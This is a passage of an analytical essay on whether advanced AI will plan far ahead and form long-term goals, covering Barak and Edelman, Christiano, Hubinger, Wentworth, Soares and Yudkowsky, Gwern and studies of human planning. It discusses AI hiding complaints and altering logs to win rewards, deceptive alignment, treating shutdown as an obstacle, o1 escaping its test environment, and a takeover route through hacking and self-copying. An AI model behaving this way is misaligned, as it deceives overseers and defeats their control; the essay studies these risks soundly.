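(γₑ − γ) R / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[ log(2SAΠ / δ) / 2n ]

compared with the best possible policy. R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, Π is the number of policies that can look best at the planning rate γ, and n is how many times the agent has tried each action in each state. The part before the plus sign is the price of ignoring distant rewards, and it shrinks as γ approaches γₑ. The rest is the price of a faulty model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

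Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 stretches the horizon from about 10 steps to about 100, and multiplies the factor in front of the square root by 100. The agent would need at least 10,000 times as much data to cancel that increase. The formula only gives an upper limit on the loss, but experiments showed the same pattern. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions each, and set γₑ at 0.99. With data from 5 to 50 short runs, the best planning rate averaged well below 0.99, and it rose with more data.

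They found something similar when the agent had an accurate simulator but limited time to use it. In a task where a robot explores a grid for valuable rocks, the planner could run 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations before each decision. Looking a moderate number of steps ahead always worked best, and the best number of steps increased with the number of simulations.

Fairly short plans also worked best in recent experiments with learned world models. *HaM-World* (2026) tested one on four simulated control tasks, with replanning from a fresh observation after every step. The best look-ahead was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, planning took three to five times as long as with the usual 6, and results on three of the four tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% lower. Better short-range prediction does not always improve long-range planning. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026),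 the version of a world model that best predicted the next step was the worst of three at long-horizon planning on a navigation task. The versions also differed in how much past information they used, so prediction accuracy may not have been the cause.

These results support part of Barak and Edelman's case. A system with a poor model of the world should not rely on long plans, however much computing power it has. Lefebvre and Durand (2025) found in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that a shorter horizon may help especially when an agent cannot see everything that matters, as is the case for anyone running a company.

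But the same results suggest that better models justify longer plans. *POMRL* (2022) found that the best horizon lengthened as an agent collected more data or started with more accurate prior knowledge. By this reasoning, an AI that understood markets better than people do could usefully plan further ahead than they can. Barak and Edelman's argument needs the stronger claim that the important errors will remain however much anyone learns. Randomness alone doesn't establish this. The problems Jiang and colleagues studied were random too, and an agent that knew the exact odds would have lost nothing by using the full horizon. A casino, for example, can plan years ahead because it knows the odds, even though it can't predict the next spin.

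A good planner can also vary its horizon. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained agents to look further ahead where their model was accurate and less far where it was not, which made learning more efficient. A company might likewise plan its power supply 20 years ahead and its advertising three months ahead.

### Why training favours short tasks

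Barak and Edelman also argue that long-term AI is hard to train, which is a separate reason to expect short-term AI. If a system gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step carries some risk of a dead end, its chance of reaching the reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 5% risk per step, the system finishes a 10-step task 60% of the time but a 100-step task only 0.6%. At 200 steps it succeeds about once in 28,000 attempts, and it learns almost nothing from the failed attempts. Games partly avoid this problem because they allow few moves and let a program return to an earlier position and try again.

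The claim weakens if the risk per step is lower. At 1% per step, the system finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time. A model that is already competent before reinforcement learning starts therefore gets a usable signal over much longer tasks, and rewards for partial progress help further. When Barak and Edelman wrote, reinforcement learning had worked mainly in games and other simple settings. Developers have since made it a standard part of training language models, particularly on programming and mathematics. Answers to these problems can often be checked automatically, so this work is still short-term in the essay's sense.

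One critic thought the argument depended on nobody inventing a way around these difficulties. Barak replied to another reader that training over longer horizons already needed more and more tricks. He argued that if costs rise quickly while benefits level off, the most economical horizon could for a long time remain far too short for planning a takeover. This economic argument could fail if even a small advantage from longer-horizon training gave companies a reason to pay for it.

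Barak and Edelman expected developers to train many powerful systems on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word, even if people later used them for long tasks. They also doubted that on-the-job experience would change such systems much, because a worker reads in a year only a tiny fraction of the text that an AI trains on.

### Long-term goals from short-term training

Barak and Edelman argue that a system trained on short tasks won't reliably develop long-term goals unless those goals are connected to the training objective. They imagine an AI programmer that is rewarded in training whenever its code passes a set of tests. Once in use, it also writes the tests for its own future work. The worry is that it could write a faulty test, accepting a low score now to collect easy rewards later. They think this worry is unfounded, because training rewarded each task separately and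 never rewarded doing worse on one task to do better on the next.

GPT-3, for example, was trained to predict the next token of human text. A model optimized instead to make all its own output as predictable as possible could repeat "blah" forever, since the next "blah" is easy to predict after ten repetitions, but GPT-3 did not do this.

Christiano agreed that AI would probably be best at short, well-defined work, but described two ways in which training for such work could still produce long-term goals. In one, developers judge an AI programmer by results, such as what users report in the first hour. This rewards good code, but it also rewards hiding complaints and altering logs. If the developers discover the tampering a month later and train the system not to do it, the system might learn to be honest, or it might learn to avoid only tampering that people would catch within a month. In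 the second case, it would now care about what happens a month later, and each further correction could extend its goals further into the future. Christiano guessed that tampering had about a 40% chance of becoming a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022.

Edelman doubted that companies would let this continue, because some of the damage would be visible and a dishonest AI would hurt a firm much as a dishonest employee does. Another participant compared the problem to climate change, where most of the harm falls on people other than the polluter, and expected companies to train away visible misbehaviour without finding its cause. Barak favoured using separate AIs to write, test and evaluate code, each with a simple measure of success that people could understand. Christiano also liked having AIs check one another, but he was unsure that people could judge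 a dispute between systems with far more knowledge of software than they had.

His other route is known as deceptive alignment. Suppose that partway through training, a system acquires some long-term goal and understands that training will change that goal if the system performs badly. It then has a reason to perform well in order to keep the goal. Many different long-term goals would lead to the same good scores, so developers could not tell from the scores which goal the system had. Christiano called the idea speculative, and put the chance at about 25% that it would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and that simple fixes would not solve it.

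This second route provides the connection the essay requires between the long-term goal and the training objective, because good performance serves the goal even though the developers never rewarded the goal itself. Edelman's best objection was that an ulterior motive is inefficient. A system that simply wants to do the task can improve throughout training, whereas one with an ulterior motive has to work out afresh each time that doing the task well would serve that motive. He expected training to favour the simpler system. He also pointed out that deception would have to arise extremely consistently for only AIs with long-term goals to be powerful. Christiano accepted that occasional deception would be much less dangerous, but thought it could still cause trouble if developers could not tell which systems were deceptive.

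### Simple plans and strong skills

Another critic accepted the essay's main premise but rejected its conclusion, arguing that an AI with no special talent for long-term strategy can avoid elaborate strategies and rely on its strengths. The critic imagined a system that breaks into computer networks, spreads copies of itself, and then uses superior engineering to build machines so that it no longer needs human help. Each stage takes great technical skill, but the overall plan can be described in a few lines.

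This reply separates how distant a goal is from how complicated a plan must be to reach it. Barak and Edelman's arguments about unpredictability count against complicated plans but mostly don't apply to simple plans with a distant goal. The mathematics of reinforcement learning shows that a system can even pursue a distant goal without looking ahead, by acting on stored values. The scenario still assumes that nobody stops the AI at any stage, and the defenders would have AI too. Barak expected hackers and defenders to keep racing to find security flaws, both with better tools. Christiano was less confident, because the AIs that people relied on for defence might share the attackers' faults and join them.

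The balance between the two sides also depends on how quickly an AI could improve its own skills. Barak and Edelman cite evidence for scaling laws, the regular ways in which performance depends on computing power and data. They infer that a system could not improve without limit just by rewriting its own software. Christiano replies that research keeps reducing the computing power needed for a given level of performance. Both can be right, since a system may face a limit and still be far from it.

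### Keeping AI to short-term work

If short-term AI can supply most of the benefits, developers could try to build only that. Barak and Edelman suggest that developers might also extract short-term parts from a long-term system and use them separately. They note that a solution is usually easier to check than to find, so people could benefit from ideas they could never have had themselves. For example, undergraduates learn quantum mechanics, although it took centuries of science to discover. Christiano thought the extraction idea was worth mentioning, but he saw no convincing example of it and said it was unclear how anyone would do it even in principle.

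Eric Drexler had already proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could be a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task, with no single agent pursuing its own aims across all of them. One service might design a bridge and another might look for faults in the design. A service could also draft a 30-year plan for a port in an afternoon and then stop. Its own goal would extend only to handing over the document, so limiting AI to bounded tasks does not require limiting how far ahead it can plan.

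In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different system, a "Scientist AI" that would form theories about the world and answer questions about them, with an estimate of its uncertainty, but would not act to bring anything about. Developers could use it to estimate the risk that another system's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop this kind of AI. The design restricts what the system does with its predictions, but not how far ahead they reach. If the future is as unpredictable as Barak and Edelman think, its warnings about distant harms would be less reliable than those about immediate ones.

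Barak, who now works on alignment at OpenAI as well as at Harvard, later argued in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that safety would not be solved on its own. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he saw exponential progress in capabilities, perhaps speeding up as AI helps to develop AI. His main example was a graph by the research organisation METR, which tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time they would take a skilled person. He thought models were also becoming better aligned, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes.

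AI's ability to complete longer tasks does not by itself refute the 2022 essay. A program that would take a person several days to write is still a short-term product in the essay's terms if someone can test it when it is finished. It would be stronger evidence against the essay if AI systems began to outperform people with AI advisors at running real companies for years. Simulated businesses can provide only a simpler and faster version of that test.

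## The view that capable systems will plan whatever they are made of

A system that ran a real company for years would meet strikes, lawsuits and broken machines that never came up in its training. Many researchers expect any system that copes with such variety to plan, whether it runs on neurons or on chips. They give three reasons. First, a general method for finding plans may take less room to store than all the habits it replaces. Second, things keep going wrong during long tasks, so finishing them takes persistence. Third, customers pay for systems that act. Only the first reason is directly about planning, and the other two need extra steps to show that a system will plan.

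### A short program in place of a long list

Vendrov's essay against search was a reply to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). That paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Evan Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that this is a very mechanistic definition, because it depends on what happens inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimizer under this definition, because its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to keep water in the bottle. Similarly, a neural network's skill may come entirely from the search done during training, or the network may also search when it acts.

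They use the example of a long maze to explain why training might produce a network that searches. A network could store the route as a list of turns, which would take 10,000 bits for a maze with 10,000 junctions and two choices at each. A program that finds a path through any maze it is given might take 3,000 bits, and it does not get longer as the maze grows. If training favours short programs, it might produce a solver for all mazes even though the developers trained the network on only one.

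The advantage of search grows with the variety of situations. Hubinger and colleagues measure the work of finding a good policy in bits, counting one bit each time the set of candidates halves. Suppose training can do P bits of this work in total. It can spend part of that, f(x), on building a network that does x bits of searching for itself whenever it acts. Training spreads the rest over the N different situations the network must handle, each of which is assumed to need a completely different policy. The best x is then the one that maximizes

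(P − f(x)) / N + x

The x is not divided by N because the network can direct its whole search at its current situation. Suppose P is 10,000 bits and a search worth x bits takes x² bits to build.

| Situations | Best amount of search | Stored skill per situation | Total per situation | Total without any search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
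| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Search is hardly worth building for two situations, but with 1,000 the network relies entirely on search, which gives it ten times as much to draw on as stored skill alone would.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Its weakest assumption is that the situations have nothing in common. A purchasing manager may negotiate with 1,000 suppliers, but a few sets of habits could work for nearly all of them, so the effective N may be closer to five. The model also barely accounts for the computation that search uses at the moment of acting, apart from a note that this computation caps x.

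What a system is trained on could also favour search. To predict what people will do, a system has to reason about how they pursue their aims. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it could reuse the same machinery to pursue an aim itself. They extend the point to any system that learns from data people produced, which would include language models.

### Search that does not list every plan

Vendrov's main complaint was that search takes too much computation. John Wentworth answered in 2022 that critics like Vendrov were picturing a process that generates whole plans and throws most of them away, which is not how people usually search. Someone planning a trip to the shops starts with her calendar because it is the tightest constraint. Her only free hour is on Thursday afternoon, which rules out nearly every possible trip, so she picks the shop closest to where she will be then, without comparing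 complete plans.

Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that can take any goal from a wide class and return a plan for it, by whatever method. But efficient search needs shortcuts, and shortcuts tend to be specialised. For example, heading for whatever is nearest works for shopping but not for moderating an online debate. If every new problem required new shortcuts that only long training could supply, search would not be general.

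His answer is problem relaxation, a technique that can produce shortcuts for new problems. The planner drops most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the solution as a guide to the full one. In a maze, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough estimate of how far there is to go.

Suppose a program searching a maze has reached the ends of two corridors, each four steps from the entrance. In a straight line, the exit is three steps from the end of the left corridor and nine from the end of the right one. The program tries the left corridor and finds a complete route of 12 steps. Walls can only make a path longer, so any route through the end of the right corridor must take at least 4 + 9 = 13 steps. The program can therefore use a single distance measurement to rule out every path beyond that point, without exploring any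 of them.

Wentworth adds that these shortcuts depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, checking the calendar first helps a busy person plan a meeting, a holiday or an evening at the cinema. A system could therefore learn the shortcuts for an environment once and use them for goals that never came up in training. It could also store solutions to recurring problems, such as getting to the airport. On this account, search relies heavily on amortisation, the reuse of earlier work, so each new plan takes less searching as the system stores more.

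Breaking a problem into parts saves even more. Wentworth's example is a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle. If the drive has six junctions with ten roads to choose from at each, there are a million possible routes. A planner that first picks a city halfway has only 1,000 routes to compare on each side of it. Even if it tries 20 halfway cities, it examines only 40,000 routes.

Each half of the journey is also a route-finding problem. A routine that could only find the way to Seattle couldn't find the way to Sacramento, so the system would need a separate routine for every possible stop. A routine that accepts any start and destination can call itself on each half. Wentworth concludes that training will tend to favour search processes that can take any goal, because one such process can replace many separate routines. This would hold even if the developers only rewarded trips to Seattle.

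### What remains of Vendrov's objection

Wentworth shows that search need not waste computation, but he does less to answer Vendrov's doubt that gradient descent strongly favors compactness. He argues that a compact policy fixes fewer parameters, so more settings of the network produce it. In a network of 1,000 switches, a policy that fixes 900 of them can be produced by 2¹⁰⁰ settings. A policy that fixes only 500 can be produced by 2⁵⁰⁰, so training is far more likely to find it. This is a reason to expect some preference for compact policies. But Vendrov's claim was about how that preference compares with the pressure for good answers on a fixed amount of computation, and neither he nor Wentworth offers a measurement.

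Hubinger and colleagues had already listed pressures against search, such as a penalty on running time, which favors working out answers in advance, during training. They also conjectured that neither the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem nor the one with the fewest sequential steps ever contains a search. But they expected search to become more likely in systems that can save intermediate results and return to them, as reasoning models now do in their written text. This matters a lot for Wentworth's argument from recursion, because a routine can only call itself if the network can run it again.

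Another difficulty is that gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and half a search procedure may be useless. *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, an essay that its author labels highly speculative, proposes a path on which every step brings some benefit. A network learns to play games in which a character runs and jumps past enemies. At first it has fixed reactions, such as jumping when something flies towards it. If the height of the jump changes from level to level, it learns to test the jump and adjust. If the jump button also fires a gun on some levels, and there are too many such combinations to memorise, the network needs some way to judge whether an adjustment worked, which means representing a goal.

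Testing adjustments in the game can get the character killed, so the network's next improvement is a rough internal model for trying them out. Once that model covers the character's immediate surroundings, the network can use it to compare sequences of moves, which is planning. The author expects planning to gain influence over the old reactions because it copes better with new situations. Each stage is plausible, but as the author says, nobody has observed the whole process.

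The case for search is therefore strongest for systems that face varied problems and can run the same routine repeatedly. Even those systems need not plan far ahead, because a general-purpose search could be used only for goals ten minutes away. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that they assume search gives a system coherent goals, and that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for such goals.

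### Returning to the target after every setback

Another argument is based on how systems behave and makes no assumption about the mechanism. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (Soares, 2023) responds to people who pointed out that language models did not seem to want anything. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says a system wants an outcome in the behaviourist sense if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. People don't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might reasonably start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. A chess program that wins whatever its opponent does already wants checkmate in this sense.

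Soares thinks that wanting of this kind and success at long tasks are more or less the same thing. Large engineering projects bring many surprises, and a system that drifts to a new aim after each one will rarely finish. If a project has 20 setbacks and the system returns to its original aim after each one 90% of the time, it will still be pursuing that aim at the end in only 12% of attempts. If it returns 99% of the time, it will still be pursuing the aim in 82%. Soares calls the connection almost tautological, and says that an AI that did well at long tasks without behaving as if it wanted things would be a contradiction or an extreme surprise.

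Soares had explained in an earlier discussion why a system could not avoid all this by working everything out in advance. He used the example of a biologist's experiments. Ten experiments with five possible results each can turn out in almost ten million ways, and a complete plan would need an entry for every one. The planner would also have to interpret results that never occur, while a reasoner who waits only has to interpret the ten that do.

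This fits better than one might expect with Barak and Edelman's view that planning far ahead brings little benefit. Surprises make a detailed ten-year plan useless, but they also make it more important to return to the same goal after each one. A system could do that by planning only a week ahead while keeping the same goal for ten years.

Returning to a target does not always require planning, either. A thermostat returns to its set temperature without planning, and stored responses can handle familiar setbacks. Planning becomes hard to avoid when the setback is unfamiliar, such as when a supplier's factory burns down in the same week that a government bans the only substitute. Soares's argument therefore supports the expectation that capable systems will plan to the extent that long tasks contain obstacles for which training provided no stored response.

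He also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that the target a system keeps returning to need not be the one its developers trained it on. He appeals to human evolution, and expects an AI's actual aims to be a complicated mix of things that went along with success in training. For example, a system trained to finish software projects might end up aiming to pass tests. If its developers then tried to shut it down, the shutdown would be another obstacle for a system already skilled at getting round them.

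### The argument in the 2025 book

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made the case to a wider audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The thesis of its third chapter, "Learning to Want", is given in *Resources for Chapter 3* on the book's website. It is that building AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them want things, where wanting again refers only to behaviour. According to the book, as developers demand success on harder problems, including ones the AI has never seen, gradient descent strengthens whatever habits of thought help to solve them, such as making plans and refusing to give up. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describe tenacity as "a property of moves that win" rather than of a particular kind of mind.

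*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, from the same website, applies the argument to medicine more tentatively. Perhaps a simple drug could cure Alzheimer's disease, and an AI with good intuitions about drugs might find it without much persistence. Yudkowsky and Soares think cancer is more likely to require a deep understanding of human biology, though they are not sure. They are fairly confident only that ageing would require a dogged and strategic AI. So even on their account, the need for persistence depends on the problem, and people can't always tell beforehand how much a problem will require.

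The book cites a computer-security exercise for OpenAI's o1 model as evidence that existing systems already show such drive. The exercise was broken, and o1 got out of its test environment to fix it. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that OpenAI had trained the model to solve puzzles in general rather than to hack. The blogger cipher, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2*, replied that people read intent into winning moves after the fact. A weather model does more arithmetic than a person could, but nobody thinks this means it wants to win. o1 might have been lucky, or the environment might have contained an opening that the testers overlooked.

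This is a good objection to relying on a single incident. Soares's own definition of wanting requires success from many starting points and against many obstacles, so one escape cannot establish it. A better test would be to close the opening that o1 used, see whether it found another, and then close that one too.

Developers worried about persistence might try to train systems that give up sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* that passivity conflicts with usefulness. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they add that pushing towards an outcome without limit is a simpler and more stable structure for a planner than pushing a moderate amount. A moderate planner must also refrain from building anything else that would push harder on its behalf. This may be true of planners in the abstract, but applying it to trained networks requires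 assuming that training favours simple structures, which Vendrov disputes.

### Whether good advice amounts to wanting

Christiano thought that Soares conflated two meanings of "wanting". A system can be very good at saying which action would produce the most of some outcome X without wanting X. One can test this by asking it about a different outcome, Y. If it answers just as well, its skill lies in predicting which outcomes actions lead to, and the person asking supplies the goal.

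In 2023, language models could already suggest ways around obstacles when asked, so by Soares's definition they already wanted things to some degree. Christiano argued that this kind of wanting is not enough for arguments about AI risk, which depend on wants that people cannot change with a new instruction or discover by testing.

He did expect more capable systems to be more likely to want things. He attributed this to training that rewards success across many contexts, which could lead a system to want the reward or something correlated with it, and he gave the length of the tasks no special role. One participant defended Soares by saying that a system that wants whatever its prompt specifies still wants something, and that whether people can see and control its wants is a separate matter. This defence supports Soares's claim as he worded it, but makes the claim much less alarming.

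If an AI only gives advice, people could still use it for a long task by asking for the next step again and again. Soares doubted that this would help, because the advice might consist of moves nobody understands, like a chess program's. People would then have to trust the adviser as much as they would an agent.

Another participant described a form of training meant to keep the AI from adopting the distant goal. For a six-month project, a human reviewer rates each hour of the AI's work by how well it seems to serve the project. The AI learns to do things the reviewer will think are useful, and only the reviewer needs to care about the result at six months. Companies work partly like this, since most employees can do their jobs without caring about the ten-year strategy. However, the AI would never learn good moves that the reviewer could not recognise. It is unclear how much this would reduce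 performance, but the loss could be large on the hardest tasks.

### A prediction about novels

One commenter asked Soares for predictions that could prove him wrong, and offered some of their own. The commenter expected AI to do long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without pursuing any general goal across different situations. They gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025, AI could write novels that judges in a blind comparison would prefer at least half the time to a random novel from a typical American bookshop. If that happened, they gave an 85% chance that systems about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. They expected most of the apparent agency to come from software around the model that prompts it to plan, criticise its draft and try again.

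The deadline has passed, but the result for the novels could not settle the argument, which depends on whether the winning system is still a tool. The commenter admitted to having no test for this that Soares's side would accept. Another participant suggested that the most tool-like systems have no preferences about the outside world except those that their current input gives them. This was not meant as a definition of a tool, since an idle rock would also meet this condition. A calculator meets it even when it is part of a machine that pursues a goal. Similarly, a language model could meet it while the whole system built around it does not, so both sides could claim to be right about the same product.

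One critic of Soares conceded that this picture depends on an agent's goals coming from instructions that people wrote, and that it would fail if most of the agent's power came from reinforcement learning. Developers already used some reinforcement learning on language models in 2023, but they have since used it on a much larger scale. The picture is therefore less secure now, though how much less depends on how much of the models' skill comes from reinforcement learning and how much from imitating human text.

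### Three ways out

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, later reviewed Soares's post and agreed with its core, but thought it established much less than some readers supposed. He pointed out that someone relieved that AI does not chase distant goals on its own is describing the same fact as an investor disappointed that it cannot found and run a company, so progress for the investor is bad news for the first person. However, he saw nothing in the post to show that the outcome must be disastrous, and he described three ways to avoid disaster.

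An AI might want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, as many people do. If its desire for integrity were stronger, it would act with integrity whenever the two conflicted. Developers could also shape the AI's desire for success so that turning on them never looked like a good way to satisfy it, for instance by rewarding the AI for how it does a task rather than for the result. Byrnes thinks this is sound in principle but doubts it is practical. People could also keep humans in the loop and decline to build AIs that pursue long-horizon goals by themselves.

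### Customers pay for action

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition would make that restraint hard to keep up. The essay answers Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. A tool of this kind calculates the best action and displays it, whereas an agent calculates it and carries it out. Branwen replies that users would really rather be driven to their destination than given directions.

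People also slow things down. If human checks take half of a process's time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the process. The human share grows as the AI gets faster. In an hour-long job with six minutes of checking, the checks take 10% of the time, but once the AI does its part in six minutes, they take half. Human supervisors may eventually also make the results worse. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs, the human partner at first added a great deal. Gwern writes that by around 2007, teams increasingly won by exploiting the opposing human's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

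He accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, or stop it in places. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that companies are building agents because it makes business sense. They cite announcements from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, whose head, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Such announcements are better evidence of what companies hope to sell than of what customers will buy.

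However, people can want a system that acts without wanting one that plans. Google Maps plans, since it compares possible routes and picks the best, but the user does the driving. A thermostat acts all day without planning. Karnofsky's tool and agent do the same calculation and differ only in whether the system then acts on the result. A company that removes the human checks from its purchasing system makes that system more autonomous, but the system may plan no further ahead than before.

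Gwern separately claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools. His proof is that an agent can always choose only to answer questions, so it does at least as well as a tool, and better when action is useful. He notes that this assumes enough data for the agent to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough horizon for exploration to be worthwhile. The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, so a developer with a limited budget might still get better answers by training the tool.

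Gwern's more concrete evidence is that systems learn faster when they can choose what to learn from. A medical trial that adapts to its results can often stop after treating a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need. But he counts many things as actions, including a network's choice of which parts of an input to focus on. A network can make that choice through a learned response, without predicting anything about the world. Designing a series of experiments is closer to planning, because each experiment's value depends on what it would let the researcher do next.

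Barak, responding to Gwern's essay, did not dispute that people would build agents or that agents would be useful. He expected very large models trained to predict static data to supply most of the intelligence, which agents would draw on. Reinforcement learning would teach a system how to use its knowledge in action, but most of that knowledge would come from elsewhere. If he is right, widespread commercial use of agents would not show that intelligence itself depends on acting.

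*Tools want to become agents* gives another reason why tools might not remain tools, and this one does involve planning. Suppose a hospital asks a planning tool how best to cut waiting times with the resources it has. Those resources include the tool itself, which may schedule better than any of the staff, so the best plan may be to let it run the appointments system. The better the tool is at planning, the more likely it is to find this option. The hospital could refuse, or rule out such plans from the start, but patients would then wait longer than necessary. If the hospital agreed, the tool would become an agent, though it might never need to plan appointments more than a few weeks ahead.

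## What the human case shows

Both sides cite humans as evidence. Some writers treat human planning as a way to make up for short lives and small brains, while Soares treats humans as an example of what selection for success produces. Judging either claim requires knowing how people plan. Psychologists understand this fairly well for problems that take seconds or minutes, but much less well for projects that take years.

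### A few moves ahead

Nobody can observe planning directly. In their 2026 review, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues explain that researchers mostly infer it from people's choices. Researchers write a computer model of how someone might think ahead, adjust it to predict that person's moves as well as possible, and then check how far ahead the model searches.

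*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) did this with a relative of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. Its model scores positions by counting useful patterns, explores the most promising line of play first, and drops lines that score badly. It also overlooks some patterns at random, as an inattentive player would. In games between 40 people, the model predicted the exact move 41% of the time.

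The model matched people best when it looked four to six moves ahead. That count includes the opponent's replies, so six moves means three for each player. Only the first few moves form a definite plan. Even so, the estimate is higher than those in earlier studies.

Practice made people plan further ahead. Thirty people played five sessions each, and their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move in all. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the chess Elo scale. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Depth also rose with experience among 1,000 people who played the game at home on a phone app. But when players had 20 seconds for a move instead of 5, they planned more deeply, overlooked more patterns, and played no better.

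Beginners seem to look less far ahead. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 302 people played board games from a set of 40 new ones against other first-time players. A model that looked one move ahead predicted their moves better than one that looked about five moves ahead. Models that looked further ahead did about as well only near the end of a game, when fewer moves were available.

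In these games, players planned further ahead as they gained experience. If planning only made up for a lack of experience, they would have planned less. One likely reason for the increase is that searching ahead is itself a skill, because a player has to hold imagined positions in mind and judge them. Experience can improve this skill while also supplying better habits.

The growth may not continue indefinitely. Psychologists have long argued over whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from searching ahead. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) also discusses this question. The evidence from chess is mixed. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite experiments in which time pressure, or counting backwards while playing, affected experts more than novices, which suggests that experts rely on search. Other experiments found no difference in how the two groups search. One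 proposal is that novices become experts by searching deeper, and experts then become grandmasters by getting better at recognising patterns.

A beginner who looks only one move ahead can still imagine a distant outcome. Collins and colleagues asked another 238 people to judge, from the rules alone, how fair a new game would be. Their answers fitted a model that plays through about six imagined games, choosing each move by looking one step ahead. The model can reach the end of a game because it follows a few possible sequences of moves rather than comparing every alternative.

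### Where people stop thinking

People also adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants collected gems in problems that required planning between one and eight steps ahead. For each kind of problem, the model that best matched their first attempts planned only as far ahead as the problem required. So people can plan eight steps ahead when a small, clear problem requires it.

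They plan that far ahead by ignoring most of the possibilities, and sometimes they ignore the wrong ones. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, asked 46 volunteers to move between six boxes on a screen. From each box the volunteers could move to either of two others, and every move won or lost points. They had to plan two to eight moves ahead, and eight moves allow 256 sequences.

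A few moves carried a large loss (70 points for one group). The best sequence sometimes included that loss because it led to a gain of 140 points, for a net gain of 70. Volunteers often took this route in short problems, but when the same choice came later in a longer problem, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain. They seemed to stop considering a sequence as soon as it led to a large loss.

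Stopping the search at a large loss could be a sensible way to save effort, so Huys and colleagues varied how much avoiding such losses lowered a volunteer's best possible score. It never lowered the score in the group with losses of 140 points, but it did in the group with losses of 100 points, and by more in the group with losses of 70. The tendency to stop was about as strong in all three groups, which is why Huys and colleagues describe it as a reflex. A simple dislike of losing could not explain it, because the stopping rule still improved the model's predictions after the researchers accounted for losses feeling worse than equal gains.

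Kuperwajs and colleagues describe other ways people reduce the work of planning. In similar tasks, people break a long sequence into smaller subtasks. In one fast game, players traced a path through disks scrolling down a screen. Under pressure, they looked less far ahead or updated their plans less often, but kept their calculations precise. People may also simplify how they represent a problem before they start planning. For example, someone crossing a crowded room can plan a path around the tables without representing the pictures on the walls.

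### When planning is worth the effort

The standard test of whether people plan or follow habit is the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) presents it as a game about space travel. A player chooses between two spaceships. One flies to a red planet 70% of the time and to a purple planet 30% of the time, and the other does the reverse. On arrival, the player picks one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts slowly during the game.

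Suppose the player takes the ship that usually goes to the red planet, lands on the purple planet by chance, and finds treasure. A player who repeats whatever led to treasure will take the same ship again, while one who plans will switch ships, because the other ship is more likely to reach the purple planet. Most people's choices show a mixture of the two strategies.

Kool and colleagues then found in simulations that planning earned almost nothing extra. Part of the reason is that the choice of ship has little effect on how often people find treasure. If the best alien on one planet gives treasure 60% of the time and the best on the other gives it 50% of the time, the right ship leads to treasure 57% of the time and the wrong ship 53%, a difference of only four pieces of treasure per 100 trips.

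They found five features of the task that made planning nearly worthless:

- the chances of treasure were too similar;
- they changed too slowly for quick adaptation to matter;
- the ships sometimes went to the wrong planet;
- the second choice reduced the importance of the first;
- each result, treasure or nothing, revealed little about an alien's true worth.

Changing any one of these five features made little difference, but changing all of them made the link between planning and reward about 230 times as strong. When 406 people played either the original game or the improved one, those who played the improved one relied more on planning.

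Chess players also seem to plan more when planning is more useful. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an analysis of 12.5 million online games, which found that players spent more time on positions where a deeper search would improve their move. Stronger players did this more than weaker ones.

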